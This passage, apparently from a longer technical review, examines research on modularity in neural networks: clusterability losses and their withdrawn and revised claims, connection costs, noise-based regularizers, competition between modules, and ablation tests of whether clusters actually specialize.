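Before fine-tuning, the scores for four or more clusters are close to chance, and three are slightly below it. Clusters fitted to the weights should score higher. These scores look more like those of arbitrary blocks, or of clusters numbered differently on the two sides of the matrix, so they are weak evidence that Pythia has no better division.

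The almost perfect scores after fine-tuning understate the connections between clusters, because squaring makes small weights count for less. With four clusters, these connections hold only 3.4% of the squared weight, but they are spread over three quarters of the matrix, so the typical weight between clusters is about 11% as large as the typical weight within one. If the sizes of the weights are distributed similarly in both groups, the connections between clusters still hold about a quarter of the absolute weight, which the n-cut uses, and almost two fifths with eight clusters. The only way to find out how much damage deleting these weights would do is to delete them and run the model.

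The Pythia table also gives no language-modelling losses, so it doesn't show how the higher scores affected performance. For GPT-2 small, Golechha and colleagues defined the "maximum clusterability" of a layer as the highest C it can reach without a loss of performance. They trained with the clusterability loss until C stopped rising or performance began to fall, doing this separately for each layer's MLP input and output matrices. The input matrices reached higher scores than the output matrices in every layer except the first.

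An analyst can study the clusters of an entire MLP layer separately only if both matrices are clusterable, so the less clusterable output matrix limits how well the layer can be separated. The separate measurements also don't show how clusterable all the layers can be at once. A model might tolerate separation in one matrix because the other layers compensate for it, and those layers might no longer be able to compensate under the same restriction. Golechha and colleagues trained all the MLP input matrices of GPT-2 together, but not the output matrices.

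Golechha and colleagues judged this combined run by the training loss on the Wikipedia subset. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia normally lowers this loss even without clustering, so comparing the result only with the original model could hide harm from clustering. For their later tests, they therefore used a comparison model fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of epochs without the clusterability loss. They also stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting. Measuring the harm properly would require comparing the two models' losses on held-out Wikipedia text and on other kinds of text, because a model can adapt to a narrow dataset while losing abilities that the dataset doesn't exercise.

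### How the claims changed

The 2024 paper appeared in September, and its authors presented it at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. They already expected the trade-off between clusterability and performance to become harder on larger models and more difficult tasks. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, a separate paper by a partly new group, followed in February 2025. It covers the squared score, the arbitrary blocks, the addition transformer and the language models.

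Some of the image results in the two papers are identical. Clusterability with two clusters is 0.6 in both, and the differences in effective circuit size (the share of parameters left after pruning for one label) match to the decimal for every CIFAR-10 and MNIST label. Networks trained with a different loss and different clusters would be very unlikely to produce the same figures. Either the 2024 code already used the method described in the 2025 paper, or the 2025 paper reuses the old results. The two papers therefore count as one experiment on these image classifiers, so the second does not replicate the first.

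On 26 July 2025 Golechha withdrew the 2024 paper. In the withdrawal notice, Golechha and colleagues explain that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that further experiments showed "the techniques did not scale well", and they refer readers to the 2025 paper for corrected results. The third version of that paper, from the same month, has a more neutral title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, without the earlier claim that the training aids interpretability. They also changed their conclusions, and now report that clustered models have smaller circuits but don't specialize more by task than ordinary ones.

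The third version also adds an experiment on Gemma, a family of language models from Google, in which the clustered model performed worse. This contradicts the general statement, kept from the earlier versions, that clustering does not reduce performance. The test loss supports that statement for the addition transformer. For the image classifiers, the paper supports it only with a brief remark. For GPT-2, it follows partly from how maximum clusterability is measured, since training stops when performance starts to fall.

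As of October 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the clusterability loss or tried it on a larger scale. In the nearest larger effort, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, but they didn't assign neurons to clusters. They found that sparser weights made models more interpretable but less capable, and that larger models achieved better combinations of the two. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remained difficult. Nobody has published a comparable study of block structure across model sizes, so it is unknown whether Gemma did worse because larger models are harder to separate or because this particular run used too large a λ, unsuitable blocks or too little training.

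## Networks that become modular without being trained on the score

The n-cut penalty and the clusterability loss both reward the score, so a good score after training mainly shows that the optimization worked. A good score is stronger evidence of modularity if training rewarded something else, such as short connections or resistance to noise, because nothing in the loss pushed the network to exploit flaws in the score.

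### A cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the idea that biological networks become modular because connections use up resources. They evolved small networks instead of training them by gradient descent. In each of 25,000 generations, a program selected the fitter members of a population of 1,000 networks and made randomly mutated copies of them. Each network received eight pixels and had to report whether the left four and the right four both contained an "object", meaning one of a set of patterns.

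In 50 runs, Clune and colleagues selected for accuracy alone. In another 50, they also selected for a low connection cost, the summed squared length of all connections, but took it into account only a quarter of the time. The runs with the cost ended with a median Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 without it, and a slightly higher median accuracy, 100% compared with 98%.

Clune and colleagues then checked whether the modules matched the task. They divided each network into two groups, using the split with the highest Q. The left and right pixels fell in different groups in 56% of the runs with the connection cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost and none without it, the network contained one neuron that computed the correct answer to the left half of the problem every time and another that did the same for the right half.

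These checks are more informative than Q, because networks with low connection costs tend to have a high Q regardless of what they compute. Clune and colleagues found this tendency even in randomly generated networks. A chain of twelve neurons, each connected only to the next, has a Q of about 0.48 when divided into three groups of four, although it performs a single computation. The connection cost also raised Q on a problem that required information from all eight pixels at once, though by less than on the divisible problem.

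Q was still 0.35 when Clune and colleagues placed the pixels in random order, so the modularity didn't depend entirely on the left pixels lying next to each other, which might lead a cost on length to favor grouping them. A cost on the number of connections also worked about as well as a cost on their length.

The modules also made the networks easier to adapt. When the task changed from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side, networks evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to solve it, compared with 65 for networks evolved without one. Selecting for accuracy alone doesn't favour modular networks, because perfect solutions exist across a wide range of connection costs and Q values. Only the perfect solutions with the lowest connection costs were consistently modular. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues,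 2015) later found that a connection cost also leads networks to arrange their modules hierarchically.

### Placing neurons in space

Liu and colleagues brought a similar cost to gradient descent with brain-inspired modular training. They assign every neuron a position, with each layer in a row, and add this penalty to the loss:

λ · Σ (length of the connection) · |weight|.

If all connections had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Suppose the neurons within each layer of the running example are 1 apart and the layers are 0.1 apart. If we measure length as horizontal plus vertical distance, a straight connection has length 0.1 and a diagonal one has length 1.1, so the penalty on a diagonal weight is eleven times the penalty on a straight one of the same magnitude.

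Gradient descent can get stuck when a neuron is useful but in the wrong place. For example, x1 might reach y1 only through h2, and x2 might reach y2 only through h1. The two chains are separate, but with weights of 1, the penalty on their four diagonal connections totals 4.4. To shorten them, gradient descent would have to build new connections while dismantling the old ones. Liu and colleagues' program therefore periodically swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, if this lowers the penalty. Swapping h1 and h2 reduces it to 0.4 and leaves the function unchanged.

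In one test, the network had to compute two formulas, one using only x2 and x4 and the other only x1 and x3, and it split into two parallel parts with the correct inputs. The test loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On another formula it rose elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. Liu and colleagues judged modularity mainly by looking at drawings of the networks, in which small weights appear as lines too thin to see. They don't report an n-cut or a comparable score, so how separate the parts are remains uncertain.

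Parallel parts can also depend on each other. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three such parts and reached 100% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed one part at a time, accuracy fell to 15%, 29% or 34%. They compare the three parts to majority voting for error correction, but a majority vote among three reliable voters should still work without one of them. More likely, each part supplies evidence that the other two lack, so an analyst would have to understand how all three combine.

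### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete used noise instead of a connection cost. During training, they added noise to each hidden neuron's output h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the noise has the same strength whatever the neuron's output. With α = 1, it resembles the irregular firing of biological neurons, and with α = 2, its typical size is proportional to the neuron's output.

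Their network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. It formed four clusters with α = 1 or 2, but none with α = 0. The reason lies in how much the noise adds to the expected squared error. For one hidden layer, this is

σ² · Σ w² · |h|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum covers every outgoing weight w, multiplied by the activity of the neuron it comes from. With α = 0 the activity drops out, leaving an L2 penalty, which doesn't distinguish between separate and mixed solutions.

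Noise with α = 2 doesn't distinguish between the straight and rotated versions of a linear network either. In the linear version of the running example, the straight network has an expected extra error of σ²(x1² + x2²). Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees changes neither the sum of its squared activities nor the squared outgoing weight of each neuron, so the extra error is the same. Qian and colleagues confirmed that a linear network stayed mixed. Nonlinear networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off, became less modular than those with ReLUs.

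They then replaced the noise with a regularizer that sums w² · h² over all layers, and it produced the same four clusters. Dropout did too, because switching off a neuron at random creates noise in proportion to its output. This fits the earlier results of Filan and colleagues, whose pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 8.35 with dropout and 8.88 without it.

The clusters also changed with the task. When the task mixed two of the inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three clusters and the later layers had four. When the task mixed two of the results at the end, only the last layer combined them.

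But a network needs a lot of data to find the clusters. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, it needs training points close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of points grows roughly as D · m^D for D inputs, where m is the number needed along one dimension. If m is 5, four inputs require about 2,500 points and eight require about 3 million. The requirement also grew exponentially in their experiments.

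Their results on generalization come from different networks, which they built with separate channels for each input. They trained these on a bell-shaped function of two variables, using only points where both variables had the same sign. The networks usually also got the function right where the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse, but two or three of 20 runs learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well. These results show that a suitable modular design can improve generalization, but not that the regularizer does. They did show that the regularizer improves resistance to noise, which is less surprising because they derived it from the effects of noise.

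### When separate neurons are cheaper

*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) works out when an efficient network should represent variables in separate neurons. It calls a representation modular if each neuron depends on at most one source, or underlying variable in the data. This differs from clusterability, but if every layer is modular in this sense, the connections form separate clusters.

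Their theory covers a linear network that must encode the sources and reconstruct them exactly. Its hidden neurons cannot have negative outputs, and the network minimizes the sum of their squared activities plus a penalty on squared weights. Each neuron needs a bias large enough to raise its lowest output to zero, and this bias increases its squared activity.

Suppose two sources, s1 and s2, both range from −1 to 1. A separate code uses the neurons s1 + 1 and s2 + 1. A mixed code rotates the sources by 45 degrees, giving (s1 + s2)/√2 + b and (s1 − s2)/√2 + b. Both have the same weight penalty, so only the activity matters:

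| Values of (s1, s2) in the data | Bias b needed for mixing | Average activity cost, separate | Average activity cost, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | √2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1/√2 | 3 | 2 |

In the first dataset, both sources can take their lowest values at once, so neurons that mix them need a large bias. In the second, one source is always 0 when the other is at an extreme, so mixing incurs a smaller penalty. Dorrell and colleagues proved that the code with the smallest penalty is modular whenever all combinations of extreme values occur, even if the sources are correlated. The general condition depends on the sources' ranges and correlations, but not on the strength of the weight penalty.

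The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. One network received images with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, different neurons handled region and position when the data included every combination of the two. Leaving out combinations at the corners of the range caused neurons to mix region and position, but leaving out those along the diagonal did not. Without the penalties, the network mixed them even when they were independent.

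The theory doesn't cover every kind of modularity, and because it requires exact reconstruction, a single rare data point can determine the outcome. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare points no longer affected the network. But the theory explains why a general pressure for efficiency cannot make every network modular. If none of the variables in the data range freely, separating them may be less efficient than mixing them.

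### The halves datasets

Filan and colleagues had already run a small test of whether divisible tasks produce clusterable networks. They squeezed two MNIST images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both halves show the same digit, which is also the correct answer. In the "diff" version, the digits are random and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so it makes sense to recognize each half separately and then combine the two. They made the same two versions with clothing images, using the class numbers as digits.

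The table shows averages over five networks, with the n-cuts of shuffled copies in brackets.

| Images | Pruned | n-cut, same | n-cut, diff | Test accuracy, same and diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 10.04 (10.10) | 9.87 (10.31) | 99.3%, 92.6% |
| MNIST | Yes | 8.92 (9.04) | 8.46 (9.18) | 99.5%, 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.78 (9.92) | 9.88 (10.25) | 94.0%, 71.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.45 (8.80) | 8.64 (9.05) | 94.7%, 72.4% |

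Relative to their shuffled copies, the "diff" networks are more clusterable than the "same" networks in every row. All 20 "diff" networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, compared with 13 of the 20 "same" networks. In absolute terms, the "diff" networks have lower n-cuts on MNIST but higher ones on Fashion-MNIST.

This agrees with the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, since the "diff" version includes all combinations of digits and the "same" version includes only matching pairs. But the "diff" task is also much harder, which could affect the weights in other ways. Filan and colleagues don't report whether the clusters separate the left half from the right, which is the check that made the result for the evolved networks convincing.

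In another experiment, MLPs learned to memorize 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, a task with no obvious parts. After pruning, their n-cut averaged 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles, and each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The gap of 0.41 is as large as that for the pruned "diff" networks on Fashion-MNIST. Relative clusterability can therefore arise from learning alone, without separable subtasks, so the shuffle test seems less specific to divisible tasks.

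Mixing datasets didn't help either. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. They expected a lower n-cut than for either dataset alone if different regions of the network specialized in the two kinds of image. Instead, the n-cut fell between the values for the two separate datasets.

### Competition between modules

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, separate modules by when the network uses them. They divide a layer of 512 neurons into modules (four, for example) and measure how strongly each module responds to an input. They keep the module with the strongest response on and switch off the others. In the main version, the modules have soft, overlapping borders, so neurons near a border can contribute to more than one module, and each module's width is learned.

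An extra loss term encourages a clear winner for each image and spreads the wins evenly across modules, since otherwise one module could win every time. The term doesn't use the class labels or reward weak connections between modules.

Rossigneux and Haroun tested their competition method on images from 100 ImageNet classes, alongside an ordinary network and one trained with the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues. Accuracy was 57.8% with competition, 58.8% for the ordinary network and 57.7% with the clusterability loss. They write that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy, but in this test their own method lowered it by about as much. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with the clusterability loss was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

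In the network trained with the extra loss term, the identity of the most active module carried 0.65 nats of information about an image's class, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules. The figure was 0.04 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with the clusterability loss. The extra term didn't guarantee the higher value, because sorting images by brightness could also have satisfied it. But the ordinary network's low value doesn't rule out specialization, because nothing in that network depends on which block of neurons is most active.

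Removing modules is a better test. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that won most often on its images, then removed one module at a time. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from one training run per method.

| Network | Layer | Drop on the module's own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
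| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |

Competition clearly increased the difference only in the third layer. In the second, the difference was barely larger than with ordinary training, despite the large gain in class information. The clusterability network had large differences in both layers, but one cluster in each layer had most of the classes, with 69 of the 100 in the second layer and 86 in the third. With competition, each module had between 23 and 28 classes.

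Rossigneux and Haroun also tried keeping all the modules on during training, with the extra loss term still in place. The modules still came to prefer different classes, but they relied on each other, and the network performed worse when only the winner stayed on. To get modules that work alone, Rossigneux and Haroun had to switch off the others during training as well. Networks trained this way perform worse when the other modules are switched back on. With competition in the second and third layers, accuracy was 59.4% with only the winners active and 36.2% with every module on.

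### Low cost without modules

A network can also satisfy these indirect pressures without becoming more modular. An L1 penalty is a connection cost that ignores distance, yet it made the pruned MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues less clusterable. A network can reduce its connections by using fewer neurons, even if the remaining neurons all connect to each other.

Shrinking the weights and compensating elsewhere also reduces the connection cost. If batch normalization follows a layer, dividing all the layer's weights by 1,000 has almost no effect on the network's output, because the normalization scales the signal back up. The layer's connection cost falls by a factor of 1,000, but its structure stays the same.

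The regularizer of Qian and colleagues has a similar weakness, because rescaling ReLU neurons lowers its penalty. Rescaling a neuron by 1/10 leaves the penalty on its outgoing connections unchanged but divides the penalty on its incoming connections by 100. Repeating this through the network can remove most of the penalty from every layer except the last. Rescaling doesn't help in this way under real noise with α = 2, because that noise shrinks and grows with the signal. Despite this weakness, the regularizer produced clusters in every layer in their experiments.

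Researchers can also make the score a target again by using it to choose between methods or settings. Qian and colleagues ran their main noise experiments near the strength at which the gain in modularity balanced the loss in performance. Filan and colleagues chose the strength of their clusterable initialization partly by the clusterability it produced. Such choices put much less pressure on the score than gradient descent does, but they still favour scores that are high by chance. If 20 settings are equally good and their Q values vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will be about 0.09 above the average. Clune and colleagues avoided this bias within each run by analysing the most accurate network, whatever its Q.

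## Whether high-scoring clusters do different jobs

Completely separate clusters may still do the same job, so only tests on the running network can show whether they specialize. The most controlled experiment of this kind used networks with two parts, and the researchers set by hand how separate the parts were.

### Two modules joined by a few connections

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built recurrent networks from two modules. In their main experiment, each module has 25 densely connected neurons, and the modules are linked by a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must name one particular module's digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the other module's digit otherwise.

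This task should favour specialization. Each module can recognize its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

By choosing p, Béna and Goodman control the structural modularity exactly. For this network, Newman's Q is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the modules become separate.

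They measure functional specialization in three ways:

- Probing: they freeze the trained network and train a second network to name each digit from the activations of one module.
- Ablation: they train a readout to name the digits from both modules, then silence one module and measure how much worse the readout does on each digit.
- Correlation: they keep one digit fixed, vary the other, and measure how similar a module's activations remain.

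Each method gives a score M(m, d) for how closely module m is linked to digit d, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The specialization of the network is

F = |[M(0, 0) − M(0, 1)] − [M(1, 0) − M(1, 1)]| / 2.

For example, suppose a probe on one module identifies that module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.5. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, F is 0.44. If both modules are better at the same digit by the same amount, F is 0.

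### How sparse the link must be

Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization at a Q above 0.4, which network scientists would call very modular. At a Q of 0.4, their network has about 69 connections in each direction between the modules and 625 inside each module. All three measures of specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version of the work, used modules of 100 neurons each. Two of its three measures didn't begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, when only about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were left. The third rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

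If all connections are equally strong, the block score C for the two modules is 1/(1 + p), which equals Q + 0.5. Weak specialization at a Q of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a C of 0.9, and the late rise in the 2021 experiment corresponds to a C of about 0.99. The image classifiers that Golechha and colleagues trained reached 0.99, and their Pythia models reached between 0.946 and 0.983. The comparison is rough because trained weights differ in size and those networks have other tasks and mostly more clusters, but it gives no reason to assume that clusters with a C of 0.95 are specialized.

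Such a sparse link can still matter because the modules need to exchange very little information. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so four on/off signals would be enough to pass it on, far fewer than the 69 connections available. The task loss doesn't penalize a module for learning both digits.

How the network chose its answer may have encouraged this. Each module had its own output layer, and the network used the answer of whichever module had the single largest output. Often one module made most of the decisions, which requires recognizing both digits, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman concede that this is arguably also a form of specialization, though their measures don't detect it.

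### Separable inputs and limited resources

Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the size of the modules and the architecture to see when specialization does appear.

The modules specialize only if their inputs are separable. When the two digits were often the same, the modules didn't specialize, because one digit could largely be predicted from the other. Part of this effect may come from the measure, F. If the digits always matched, a probe that could read one could also read the other, and F would be 0 whatever the modules did. The two modules specialized more strongly when they received letters from separate sets instead of digits from the same set.

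Scarce resources also help modules specialize. With separate inputs, specialization depended most on the number of connections between the modules. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker overall and depended most on module size. The modules specialized only when a single module was too small to recognize both digits. A shared output layer increased specialization, as did a bottleneck of five neurons between the modules and the output.

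In the CIFAR-10 network of Golechha and colleagues, all four clusters receive the same convolutional features and feed the same output layer. By analogy, the shared input should make the clusters less likely to specialize, and the shared output layer should make them more likely to. Each cluster has only 16 neurons per layer, but whether this limit forces them to specialize depends on how much capacity the task needs.

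Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single pair of digits. With fixed images and many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, which supplied new information at every step, it kept falling. When only one digit had appeared, both modules came to represent that digit. Measuring specialization only at the end of the computation can therefore miss specialization that existed earlier.

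All these networks are small, and Béna and Goodman fixed the number of connections instead of rewarding a score. Their results show that structural modularity doesn't guarantee specialization, even when the task divides neatly in two. But the effect of training a network on C has to be tested directly.

### Switching clusters on and off in image classifiers

Golechha and colleagues tested their clustered networks with two interventions. In the ON intervention, they silenced all clusters but one. If the network still recognized a class, the remaining cluster was sufficient for that class. In the OFF intervention, they silenced only one cluster. If the network stopped recognizing a class, the silenced cluster was necessary for it.

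In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, cluster 1 was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and cluster 3 for deer. Cluster 0 did well on ships when it was the only active cluster, and it also helped with airplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest that ships, airplanes and birds share a pointed front end, but they leave the search for such themes to future work. On MNIST, individual clusters could recognize certain digits almost on their own. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they concluded that the clusters specialize in certain labels.

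Accuracy on one class is not enough to establish this. A network that answers "truck" for every image gets all the trucks right. A cluster can therefore pass both tests for trucks without detecting anything about them. Suppose the network answers with the class that has the highest total score, and its clusters contribute as follows:

| Image | Truck score from cluster 1 | Truck score from the other clusters | Correct non-truck class, from the other clusters |
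|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | +5 | −2 | none |
| Anything else | +5 | −8 | +1 |

All other scores are 0. With every cluster on, the truck score is 3 for trucks and −3 for other images, so the network is always right. With only cluster 1 on, the network answers "truck" for every image and so gets 100% of the trucks right. With cluster 1 off, the truck score for trucks is −2, so the network misses all of them but still recognizes everything else. Cluster 1 gives the same output for every image, so only the other clusters distinguish trucks from other images, even though these tests make cluster 1 look necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks.

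The real clusters are probably less extreme, since cluster 0 helps with several classes. To rule out this explanation, one could count how often each cluster alone misclassifies other images as trucks.

The results also need a comparison with a network trained without the clusterability loss. Any division of a layer into four groups will leave some groups more important for some classes than for others by chance. If blocks of neurons in that network show the same pattern, the loss didn't cause it.

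### Two readings of the GPT-2 result

Golechha and colleagues compared the clustered GPT-2 small with the ordinary fine-tuned one on 1,000 text samples. A bar chart shows the fraction of samples for each N from 1 to 4. In the main text, they describe N as the number of clusters needed for a correct prediction. On that reading, most samples need only one or two clusters in the clustered model, while many need three or four in the ordinary model.

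In an appendix, they explain the calculation differently. They took only samples that the intact model predicted correctly, switched on one cluster at a time, and counted the clusters that failed on their own. This gives the bars almost the opposite meaning:

| N | Meaning in the main text | Meaning in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prediction needs one cluster | One cluster fails alone, and each of the other three is enough |
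| 2 | It needs two clusters | Two fail alone, and each of the other two is enough |
| 3 | It needs three clusters | Three fail alone, and one is enough |
| 4 | It needs all four clusters | All four fail alone, so it needs at least two |

The appendix is more likely to be right about the chart, because it describes the procedure step by step and explains what N = 1 and N = 4 mean.

Under the appendix's reading, a clean division of labour would put most samples at N = 3, because the one cluster responsible for each sample would succeed alone and the other three would fail. A tall bar at N = 1 instead means that, for many samples, three of the four clusters each succeed alone.

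One explanation is that several clusters redundantly supply the same information. The earlier construction, which places opaque copies of one network side by side, would pass this test perfectly. Each copy would be sufficient on its own, although none would be specialized.

Another explanation is that the clustered layers contribute little to these predictions. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every MLP layer, so the model may predict the next word correctly even when most of one layer is inactive. Training on C could weaken the layers. Removing all weights between four equal clusters deletes three quarters of a matrix. If the weights are similar in size and the inputs are uncorrelated, this halves the typical signal that reaches each neuron, unless fine-tuning enlarges the remaining weights. The model could then learn to rely more on attention and the residual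 stream.

The result is also compatible with specialization that the test doesn't reveal, since the clusters could have different jobs that most of these samples don't require.

Silencing all four clusters at once would help to separate these explanations. If the prediction is still correct, the layer isn't needed for that sample. If the prediction fails but several clusters can each restore it on their own, those clusters are redundant. Golechha and colleagues' two interventions don't include this step. Their chart also has no bar for N = 0, the samples on which every cluster is sufficient alone.

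About 30% of the ordinary model's samples were at N = 4, compared with about 1% of the clustered model's. If these percentages use the appendix's count, then at least one block of the ordinary model was enough by itself on the other 70%. A quarter of a layer is therefore often enough even without clusterability training, so we can infer little from this about whether the quarters have different functions.

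### The revised conclusion

In the third version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues found that clustered models are no more specialized by task than ordinary ones. This is the most important finding on the question. It is based on a wider range of models than the earlier claim, and it contradicts what they had set out to show.

The third version adds tests on chemistry questions, on topics such as the naming of organic compounds, oxidation states and reaction rates. Golechha and colleagues ran interventions on clustered and ordinary language models with the questions grouped by meaning at two levels. They also tested a version of Gemma with about a billion parameters and four clusters. The clustered models didn't use different clusters for different topics any more than the ordinary ones did, although distinct topics should make such a division possible.

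The third version still contains the explanations in the appendix and the conflicting description of the GPT-2 chart. A reader who sees only that chart could believe the earlier claim.

A negative result like this applies only to the tasks tested, and the clusters might divide their work in ways that don't correspond to image classes or chemistry topics. But the result does remove the main evidence that a high C brings the kind of specialization its developers wanted.

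### An independent test with mixed results

The later experiment by Rossigneux and Haroun is the main independent evidence on this loss, and its results are mixed. In their ImageNet network, knowing which cluster was most active gave almost no information about an image's class. The same was true on CIFAR-100, where it gave 0.14 nats of information with the clusterability loss and 0.11 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

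This wasn't because one cluster always had the strongest response. In the ImageNet runs with four clusters in one layer, each cluster had the strongest response to about the same number of images, but the images of each class were spread across the clusters.

Removing clusters gave different results. The table lists them by cluster for the network trained with the clusterability loss, with drops in accuracy given in percentage points.

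| Layer | Classes assigned to the cluster | Drop on those classes | Drop on all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 | 67.3 | 12.3 |
| Second | 12 | 51.8 | 15.9 |
| Second | 16 | 46.8 | 18.1 |
| Second | 69 | 31.4 | 17.3 |
| Third | 2 | 44.0 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4 | 38.0 | 12.2 |
| Third | 8 | 50.3 | 12.4 |
| Third | 86 | 21.0 | 4.9 |

In the ordinary network, the difference between the two drops was 7.3 to 13.7 points in the second layer and 5.0 to 8.9 in the third. Every cluster in the table has a larger difference than any block of the ordinary network in the same layer. These results are the best published evidence that training on C can make clusters matter for different classes.

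This evidence comes from only one run per method, and the way of assigning classes exaggerates the effect for small groups. If one cluster responds most strongly to most classes, a class is assigned to another cluster only if it activates that cluster unusually strongly. Removing that cluster is then likely to hurt those classes most. In the third layer, 86 classes were also assigned to a single cluster, leaving few for the others.

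The groups of classes weren't stable either. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 clusters and checked whether pairs of classes that shared a cluster in one network also shared one in the next. With the clusterability loss, 21.7% of these pairs stayed together from 4 to 8 clusters (23.7% expected by chance) and 11.3% from 8 to 16 (9.6% by chance). With their competition method, 28.3% and 27.2% stayed together (13.9% and 6.4% by chance).

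Each network trained on C could still have specialized clusters, but how classes are divided among them would depend mostly on that run's random initialization. That would fit the loss, which rewards separation between fixed blocks of neurons but doesn't reward grouping similar classes together.

### Clusters in networks not trained for them

Most research on the function of clusters studies networks trained only on their task, using a clustering algorithm to find groups after training. Hod and colleagues asked whether these groups have more distinctive functions than random ones.

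They reasoned from an ideal case in which every subtask is necessary and is performed by only one cluster, which does nothing else. Such a cluster would score well on both of their proxies, importance and coherence. Redundant clusters depart from this ideal because they perform the same subtask, so each can look unimportant even if the subtask is essential.

Hod and colleagues clustered a range of image classifiers with the spectral method and split each cluster by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clustered groups were important more often than expected by chance, but they weren't always more important on average.

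These findings are compatible. Suppose removing a random group lowers accuracy by 8 points. Of ten groups found by clustering, suppose removing any one of three lowers it by 20 points, and removing any one of the other seven lowers it by only 2. Those three groups matter more than a random group, but the average drop across all ten is 7.4 points, less than for random groups.

Hod and colleagues' main statistic is sensitive to such standouts. They rank each group among its random counterparts, convert the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, with low values for the most important groups, and average −log p. The average expected by chance is 0.98. If three groups out of ten rank first and seven rank last, the average is 1.12. A value above 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that the typical group is important. They report a separate measure of the average effect for that.

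The groups were reliably more coherent than random ones, but only for features other than the class label. Most of the tests on networks trained on C check for specialization by class, so they could miss a cluster that specializes in a texture or shape that many classes share.

Filan, who worked on that study, also concludes in his thesis that some but not all of the groups clustering finds are important and coherent. The thesis presents the same line of research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

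None of this applies directly to clusters that a regularizer created. In an ordinary network, strong connections between neurons develop because they help with the task, so they are evidence of function. When training also rewards strong connections within arbitrary blocks, those connections are weaker evidence, because they are partly a product of the reward.

Comparing clusters with random groups of neurons would still be useful for such networks, because it could distinguish redundant clusters from specialized ones. If four clusters are redundant copies, removing one leaves three intact, while removing the same number of neurons at random damages all four, so the cluster should be less important than the random group. If the clusters are specialized, removing one should badly damage a few classes or features, while removing a random group of the same size should moderately damage many.

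### Starting from the subtask

One can also start with a subtask and look for the weights that perform it, rather than start with a group of neurons and ask what it does. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) did this in *Are neural nets modular?* by freezing a trained network and learning a mask for each subtask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They found that common networks don't reuse the same parts when a function is needed again, so a network can contain several separate parts that do the same job.

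Béna and Goodman used a similar method as one of their measures in 2021. Their masks kept 5% of the weights, and they counted how many of these were in each module. In a network trained on C with four equal clusters, a mask for ships should have about a quarter of its weights in each cluster if the clusters aren't specialized. A mask mostly within one cluster would suggest that this cluster can recognize ships by itself.

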